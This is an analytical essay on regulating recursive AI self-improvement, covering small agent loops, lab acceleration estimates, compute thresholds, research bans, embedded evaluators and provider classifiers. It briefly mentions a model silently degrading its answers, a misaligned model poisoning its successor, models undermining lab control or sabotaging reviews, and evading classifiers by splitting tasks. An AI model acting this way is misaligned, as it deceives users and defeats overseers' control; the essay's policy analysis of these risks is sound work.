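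The research itself was poor. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model-call budget unspent.

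Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper.

After some pilot runs, they also tried a small self-improvement step by asking Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to study the failures and improve the agents' scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the main problems. Since Fable 5 had a record of exactly what had gone wrong, this is fairly good evidence that scaffold loops struggle when success has no numerical measure.

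The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had limited its abilities in that area, but they planned follow-up runs with it and with Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and other newer models may do better.

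Later work from 2026 had broadly similar results. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had checked the AI reviewers' ratings against human decisions, so they may have been too generous or too harsh. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026), a review, reports that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do, and that teams of agents did worse than their best member.

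Poor judgement would matter less if better AI came mainly from work that a computer can score. For example, a loop that can't write a good paper might still find a faster way to train a model. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

### What this means for the laptop argument

The laptop argument is right that the parts of a self-improving loop are simple and cheap. Anyone who can write a scoring program can set one up, and a ban on all such loops would apply to ordinary programming with AI.

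Its claim that ordinary computers supply all the ingredients is only partly true. It holds for a loop that runs a local model, and since August 2026 local models can be fairly capable. A loop that calls Claude or GPT-6 depends on a data centre, even if it is started from a small computer. The best results in small-loop experiments came mostly from loops that relied on data centres, so they are weak evidence about what a person could do in secret on a disconnected laptop.

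There is little evidence so far that a self-improving loop on a laptop is about as dangerous as one in a laboratory. The gains were mostly one-off improvements in speed or in scores on particular tasks, and AIDE², which was built to test whether gains compound, did not clearly show that they do. A lawmaker could therefore exempt small loops today without adding much risk from self-improvement, though an agent can still do harm with the abilities its model already has.

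That exemption could become riskier even if the loops never get better at improving agents. The woman with the email agent might gain a few points from a night of rewriting, then far more from running the same scaffold on a newly downloaded model. In 2026, downloadable models improved within months, and companies trained them using far more computing power than a laptop has.

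## Whether dangerous self-improvement needs concentrated compute, and for how long

The large AI companies run their self-improvement loops in data centres, and at least one seems to be getting a substantial speed-up. A compute rule can restrain such a loop only to the extent that the speed-up depends on many chips. The rule will also become less effective if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with far fewer chips.

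### What three laboratories report

The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks working on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing and the performance of models, including unreleased ones. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

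The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, seemingly because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

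The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the 1.4 figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to open-ended research, which agents did badly at in tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

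Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters most for a compute rule. He also explains that access to unreleased models made a difference. Results from the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in capability when Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, but that explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

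Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said, in the public version of a document, that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

The difference matters because a factor of two is now a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks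 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had passed an early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that their catastrophic risk was low.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code for inference. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. Automated researchers evidently use a lot of computing power before anyone tests their ideas.

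By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

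The companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. An index of finished models can't show the effect of faster coding until a company has trained a model that benefits from it, and researchers who spend most of their time waiting for chips gain little from writing code faster. METR's assessment deserves the most weight because outsiders carried it out, but it covers only one company.

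### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the size of that speedup.

A model's capability depends roughly on its "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose that each year a company doubles its training compute twice and its software efficiency three times, for a total of five doublings. To progress twice as fast, it needs ten doublings a year. If training compute still doubles only twice, software efficiency has to double eight times, about 2.7 times as often as before. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

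Software improves when researchers have ideas and test them, and the tests need chips. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and the number of chips stays the same, labour must grow by the square of the desired speedup, so making software progress two to three times faster takes about four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that it needs roughly ten times as much labour in total, with a lot of uncertainty.

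Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely for an earlier model. By its strict definition, a fourfold gain means the company would be just as happy without any AI assistance if its technical employees could each work four hours for every hour that passed. Kwa (2026), of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

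Cotra's estimate gives some support to the case for compute rules. If a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress, the limited supply of chips and the growing difficulty of research offset most of the benefit.

### Whether progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

Imagine a laboratory where AI does all the research and the number of chips never grows. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips do twice as much research, which speeds up the search for the next improvement. But the next improvement is also harder to find. The outcome depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Above one, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before. Below one, each takes longer. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take:

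| Returns to research | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the returns between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. That range allows for either an intelligence explosion or a gradual slowdown.

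The table leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, includes them with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, ten times the labour on the same chips gives only 3.5 times the progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. If the compute needed per experiment never fell, the returns to research would have to exceed about 1.8, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

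More efficient software trains a model of a given quality with fewer operations, so experiments on models of that quality need less compute. If the compute needed for useful experiments fell as fast as efficiency rose, the requirement would drop back to one. But the value of some ideas may be measurable only on models close to the size of the largest ones, and those experiments need more compute as the largest models grow.

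Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can substitute for compute. Their basic model implied that it can do so fairly easily. A second version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier models, implied that each is of little use without the other. Four companies over ten years don't provide enough data to choose between the two versions. Autoresearch, a program in which an agent improved a small model's training code, offers a little evidence that experiments using little compute can help improve larger models, since the changes also helped a somewhat larger model. But that model was still tiny by frontier standards.

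*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so a slowdown in chips also slows the growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete. This assumption rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, so the forecast can't be evidence against one.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Once he counts that extra research compute separately, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. He concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute.

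His formula also suggests that such a rule would have to be severe. Cutting a laboratory's research compute by 90% would reduce its software progress to about 35% of the previous rate, if its AI researchers kept the chips they run on. A 6.6-fold gain in labour would make up for the loss. By Cotra's estimate, Anthropic has already had a larger gain, so even after a 90% cut the company might progress at least as fast as it did before AI helped. A cut that also took chips away from the AI researchers would slow it further.

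*Recursive Criticality* gives a reason to doubt that limiting chips would prevent a runaway loop. It defines a reproduction number for improvements, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa / σ

Here *a* is the gain in research productivity from a more capable AI, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and review, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above one, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later rounds, and if R is below one, the effect fades. In the basic model, adding chips speeds up progress without changing R. Fast progress therefore does not prove that a runaway loop is under way, and a limit on chips would slow such a loop without stopping it. The loop could still end on its own, because research may eventually become so difficult that R falls below one again.

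The speed of a self-improvement loop also depends on how long an improvement takes to reach the next generation of AI. If R is 2 and this takes six months, a small improvement's effect can't double more than once every six months, however many chips the company has. California's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model internally would lengthen that delay, so it could slow a loop in a way that limits on chips don't.

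Rules applied to each company separately could miss a loop that runs through several. Suppose that each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to another 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, to one 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain a runaway loop alone, because each improvement would be smaller than the last. With both laboratories counted, each improvement leads to further improvements totalling 1.1 times its size, so the loop could run away. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, which in this model would raise the 0.4 figure.

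### How long a limit on training would last

Many compute rules set thresholds for a single training run, and frontier models may already fall below some of them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Neither Aguirre's cap of 10^27 nor Senator Hawley's threshold of 10^26 would have affected them. The threshold of 10^25 in Sanders and Casar's bill would be more likely to cover them.

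Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a model's final training run uses only a small part of a company's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 16 hours. The company can use the rest of its computing time to run experiments and AI researchers and to serve customers. A limit on its total chips would therefore restrain a laboratory's self-improvement loop much more than a limit on the size of each training run.

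Any fixed compute threshold also allows more capable systems as methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. *From AGI to ASI* reports slower gains, about threefold a year, for image recognition since 2012. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* attributes the improvements largely to many small changes that add up, which suggests that suppressing a few important papers would not stop the gains.

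A desktop chip that performs 10^14 operations a second can do roughly 3 × 10^21 in a year, so 10^26 operations would take it about 30,000 years. If efficiency improved sixfold every year, training the same capability on that chip would take about 5,000 years after one year of progress, 150 years after three and four years after five. Before the end of the sixth year, a person could train it on one chip in a year.

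The wait depends heavily on the rate. It is shorter for someone with eight H100s, the most that Yudkowsky and Soares would let an individual own without monitoring:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait until eight H100s suffice | Wait until one desktop chip suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 6 times | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

These figures are for chips that always run at full speed and never improve, and for an owner who has enough memory, the right training data and every new method. The first two assumptions have a modest effect. If the chips ran at a third of full speed, the wait at the sixfold rate would be about seven months longer. If the chips on sale each year were 1.5 times as fast for the same price, the desktop owner would wait a little under five years instead of nearly six. Memory is a harder problem. Woods needed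 a special program just to run a large Qwen model on his MacBook, and training a model takes considerably more memory than running it.

The calculation is also about models as capable as those of 2026, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. If the first model that could do catastrophic harm needed 100 times as much effective compute, regulators would have about two and a half more years at the sixfold rate.

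Small computers may also benefit much less from new methods than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examined an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments with important innovations from that period accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress for small models has been far slower than people had assumed.

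Someone training on a desktop would therefore probably see less than the sixfold yearly gain. If small training runs became only twice as efficient each year, the wait would be about 15 years. So the six-year figure looks too short, although a new design could work unusually well at small scale.

#### Downloads and pooled computers

However, people can run a model they didn't train. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few for inference. Once a company releases the weights, the owner of a small cluster can download them and benefit from all that training. Models small enough for a laptop follow within months, as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B did.

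The best open-weight models in late 2026 were also only months behind the best hosted ones. If a hosted model could run a dangerous self-improvement loop, an open-weight model might match it within a year or so, years before anyone could train such a model at home. A limit on training delays this only if it also covers the companies that release weights. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would prevent this only after 2030.

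People could also pool their computers. In theory, about 30,000 of the desktop chips in the example could perform 10^26 operations in a year. But they would have to exchange results over home internet connections, which are much slower than the links inside a data centre. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. An organiser would have to recruit or hijack hundreds of millions of devices, which would be very hard to do unnoticed.

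Public attempts at decentralised training have been much smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. That took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1,700 times fewer than 10^26. Barnett warns that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient ways to train over slow connections.

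A group with money could link small clusters that are each below the legal limit, which would be easier than recruiting phone owners. About 400 sets of eight H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year at full speed. At the prices Yudkowsky and Soares use, they would cost about $100 million, which a government or a large company could easily afford but a hobbyist could not. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to split a large model among them. If that failed, regulators could lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have to monitor many more owners.

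### When compute rules need research restrictions

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who works at MIRI, examines what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, even if they all wanted to. He starts from MIRI's proposed agreement, in which states forbid training above a compute threshold and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he expects better algorithms to undermine these limits, so that regulators have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters. He thinks compute rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

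He concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months. The calculations for desktop chips suggest a longer period, but he is concerned with the threshold itself. If the computation needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today will need only about 4 × 10^24 in six months. Regulators would have to lower the limit or accept more capable models. They could keep lowering it for several years before it covered equipment that many universities and small companies own.

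The argument depends partly on whether researchers need large clusters to discover better methods, which is disputed. Companies achieved the recent efficiency gains while rapidly adding chips, and a strict compute rule would end that growth. If researchers do need large clusters, the rule would slow the efficiency gains that weaken it, and might remain effective much longer than the sixfold rate implies. If small experiments are enough, thousands of people could keep finding improvements outside the monitored data centres, and regulators would need to add research restrictions much sooner.

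Restrictions on research could work for a time because relatively few people can advance frontier AI. Once an AI can do the research, anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it could continue the work. Barnett therefore counts a model that can largely automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous, even if it could do no great harm directly. He wants governments to prevent companies from training one because it may be impossible to contain afterwards. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive, and training leaves many copies on many chips. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a company has deleted them all.

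Some of the models Barnett is worried about may already exist. METR's assessment suggests that Claude is responsible for much of Anthropic's acceleration, but neither that assessment nor OpenAI's figures show that today's models could carry on frontier research without people. Nobody knows how to recognise when a model becomes able to do so. Barnett accepts this and argues that governments should act early, because they can fix a failure in chip monitoring but can hardly withdraw an algorithm once it is widely known.

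Uncertainty of this kind could justify almost any restriction at almost any time, which is a serious weakness in the argument. Barnett's immediate proposals, though, would not halt AI development or forbid any publication. He asks governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring equipment, require companies to report their progress and begin talks between the United States and China. Because these measures would not slow algorithmic progress, a government that waited before restricting research would have to start from a lower threshold and monitor many more chips.

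## How much surveillance each kind of rule would need

Chip tracking would require monitoring data centres, and research restrictions would require monitoring researchers. Under other rules, the people monitored could range from the staff of four companies to everyone who owns a computer.

| Rule | Who comes under watch | What inspectors examine | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique ban on everyone | Anyone with a computer | Programs running on private machines | Most small loops, unless software monitors every machine |
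| Technique ban on licensed developers | A few companies and their staff | Code, logs, training runs and agents' permissions | Hobbyists, unlisted firms, secret and foreign laboratories |
| Chip registry | Chipmakers, resellers and data centres | Sales records and the chips themselves | Smuggled chips, small clusters and whatever the registered chips compute |
| Research restrictions | Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, and their employers | Research plans, code, papers and sometimes private communications | Ideas that need few chips to test, and AI researchers in secret data centres |
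| Limits set by model providers | Every customer of the provider | Prompts, files and the model's answers | Open-weight models, other providers and the provider's own staff |
| Application rules | People in regulated trades and people suspected of causing harm | Licences, suppliers' records and evidence after the event | Loops inside a company before release, and misuse that nobody notices in time |

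### Bans on the technique

To catch every small loop, a government would need monitoring software on every private computer, and the software would have trouble recognising a loop. The email-sorting agent reads files, calls a model, edits a text file and repeats, much as any coding agent does. A monitor could tell the two apart only by working out what the edits were for, which in this case would mean reading the woman's email.

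Without such monitoring, a government would miss most small loops, but it could still prosecute the cases it heard about and discourage people from sharing the code.

If the ban applied only to licensed developers, the authorities could ignore private computers. Inspectors would need to see a company's code, its training records and its agents' permissions. Since autumn 2026, outsiders have had some of this access at two companies.

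### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

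METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Earlier reviewers had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions. They also worked only from the company's internal report.

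This kind of access matters for self-improvement because a self-improvement loop inside a laboratory runs long before any model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor while both are inside the company. A test of the finished successor might not reveal what had happened.

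OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, each with a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models in training, evaluations and internal use try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

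NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that access under the pilot was much more restricted than the employee-level access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers should at least be able to tell if it couldn't see something important.

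Gyges (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, but the point about authority still holds, because METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, without the legal powers of a bank supervisor.

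METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that outsiders with internal data can measure self-improvement, at least approximately. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A regulator enforcing a legal limit would need access to that evidence and the power to stop the work.

The loss of privacy would fall mainly on the employees of a few companies, who would have inspectors in their offices and perhaps in their meetings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept full-time resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. But a few inspectors could not read everything that thousands of AI agents produce, so they would need to use automated tools or examine samples.

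### Checking a ban on research

A research restriction is harder to enforce than a ban imposed on licensed developers, because useful ideas can come from outside any company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could support an international agreement like the one Scher helped draft at MIRI. The paper does not specify which research the agreement would forbid.

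Governments already know about the leading laboratories, so much of the checking there could be automatic. To protect trade secrets, an AI would read a laboratory's code and experiment logs and alert inspectors only if it found signs of forbidden research. Researchers would register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. They might also have to use monitored devices, or work in secure rooms without their phones. Inspectors would need proof that the AI had reviewed everything, that nobody had tricked it, and that it hadn't sabotaged the review.

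To find secret projects, Scher relies more on traditional methods, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this scheme and also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Intelligence agencies could look for suspicious chip rentals and hiring, and intercept communications.

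International inspectors could also interview researchers and search buildings and computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections of any facility, which the host country can't refuse, but no country has yet used this right. Scher's list also includes sting operations and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening.

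One of the more promising checks relies on the fact that using a method can take far more computing power than discovering it. A secret group might find a better algorithm on a small cluster, but it would still need a very large one to train a frontier model. Inspectors could review the training code in every large data centre for methods that weren't known before the agreement. To use its method undetected, the group would then have to build a large secret data centre, which would be easier to find than the small cluster.

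A ban on research would be hard to enforce against small experiments. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that about half the innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Yudkowsky and Soares would let a person own roughly that many without monitoring, so much forbidden research could run on hardware that nobody inspects. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

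Automation would make secret research harder to find, because a project that uses AI systems as researchers has fewer people who might reveal it. But according to Scher, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could use the same powers against political opponents or legitimate researchers. This risk is small for a whistleblower hotline but large for intercepting communications and monitoring computers, which could affect tens of thousands of researchers, most of whom would probably be obeying the law. American courts might also reject review before publication, because they have treated some computer code as protected speech.

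### Chips and controlled medicines

Critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia". Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that they resemble the American rules for medicines that people might abuse, such as Xanax. The factories that make these medicines and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and people outside the business hardly notice the system.

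Alexander admits that doctors and patients find the rules very annoying because of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. He expects chip rules to be easier to run, since fewer and larger companies make chips. He guesses that prices would rise by a few percent, and he expects the chip industry to go from about average regulation to heavier regulation than 95% of American industries. His estimates and a chip expert's varied widely, so the figures are little more than a guide to the kind of burden he has in mind.

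His case is in one respect stronger than the comparison suggests, because the medicine database includes individual patients, while Plan A's register would stop at the data centre. But medicine regulators can tolerate leaks, because a stolen box of pills harms a few people at most. A chip register meant to prevent a secret frontier project has to account for nearly every large shipment, and smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China.

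The comparison also fits a simple register of chips better than it fits checks on what the chips compute. Nobody follows patients home to see how they take their pills. Workload checks would be closer to that, although they would happen in companies' data centres rather than in people's homes.

Alexander contrasts these rules with the ban on cocaine, which led to unannounced police raids and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. A ban on recursive self-improvement that applied to everyone would be more like the cocaine ban, because there would be no licensed supply chain to inspect and the police would have to look for users.

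#### Restrictions inside personal devices

Plan A gives people some reason to fear that chip rules would spread from data centres to laptops and phones. If the world were on course to produce about twice as much consumer hardware as it does now, Plan A might limit sales with tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. At the present rate of growth, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Alexander says nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but that buyers might pay a tax until the new chips were ready.

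Much would depend on how the chips were redesigned. A chip that is physically bad at exchanging data with thousands of others would be poor at training large models, and it would not need to report anything about its owner. A chip that runs only approved software would give whoever controls the approved list a great deal of power over the computer. A later government could use that list to block an encrypted messaging app, for example.

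Scher considers something similar for AI chips, which could block models capable of forbidden research from running. The closest precedent he finds is digital rights management, the locks that film and music companies use to prevent copying, and he notes its poor record. If people broke the locks on laptops as easily, determined owners would get around the rule and it would still inconvenience honest ones.

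### Limits set by model providers

A company that hosts a model can refuse to help with certain work without changing anything on its customers' computers. Anthropic already does this for some AI research. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If a request involves one of a narrow set of tasks in frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train a model across many machines, the classifiers are meant to pass it to a weaker Opus model. The customer sees a notice of the switch.

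The policy was harsher when Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Fable would answer such requests, but Anthropic would secretly make its answers less useful. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and objects to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow other people's research. Many researchers were angry, and within two days Anthropic had switched to the visible version.

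Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that such terms only bind developers who care about complying. The classifiers also restrain developers who don't, and Anthropic's stated reason for them, in its *System Card* (2026), is that it worries about speeding up developers whose safeguards may be weaker than its own. Restraining competitors would also protect Anthropic's lead, so the policy serves its commercial interests whatever its motives.

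Frontier research is hard to distinguish from ordinary software development. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) describes training models for a small travel app with methods that only AI laboratories used a few years ago. He was writing about the secret version of the restriction, and his strongest complaint was that customers couldn't tell whether the model was restricted or had simply made a mistake. The visible notice largely resolves that complaint, but a classifier can still misjudge an app like his. Anthropic said that by September its classifiers for frontier development were among those with the fewest false alarms.

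Limits like these involve more monitoring of ordinary people than a chip register does. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including a customer's files, stored memories and web search results. Software does the checking, but employees may also get involved. Astral Codex Ten recounts that OpenAI banned the account of someone who later killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. People who object to government surveillance probably have reason to worry about this kind too, especially if a law required companies to report what they found.

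The limits are also easy to avoid. A customer can use another company's model or download an open-weight one, and might get past the classifiers by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. The limits also don't cover most self-improvement. The email-sorting agent could run on Fable 5 and rewrite its own instructions all night, because editing instructions is not on Anthropic's list. Anthropic's own researchers don't face these limits, and they used the underlying model extensively before its release.

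#### Howard's suggestion

Jeremy Howard thought Anthropic had the policy backwards. In a thread that Willison quoted, Howard proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it for that purpose. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. The agreement would also stop the leading company from using its lead to get further ahead.

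The frontier could still advance. Suppose laboratory A has the best model, and laboratory B uses it to build a better one. B now has the lead, so it has to stop using its new model for research, but A can use that model to build the next one. The two could keep overtaking each other indefinitely. Howard's rule would probably slow them somewhat, because each model would have to be available to a competitor before it could contribute to its successor. Regulators and the public would then see every generation, which they don't when a company keeps its best model to itself.

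Enforcing the rule would require watching the leader closely. Inspectors would have to know whether any laboratory had an unreleased model better than the top-ranked one, and whether its staff were using that model for frontier research. Evaluators with employee-like access could investigate both questions, but a public ranking alone would miss unreleased models.

Anthropic has a reason to refuse Howard's rule. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the company wants the world to have the option of slowing down but will not pause alone, in case the "least cautious" developers catch up. Howard's rule would give those developers the best available research assistant. He doesn't see this as a drawback, because he opposes slowing self-improvement and wants to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". His suggestion was aimed at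 companies that say they want a slowdown while using their best models to speed up their own research.

### Laws that work without catching everyone

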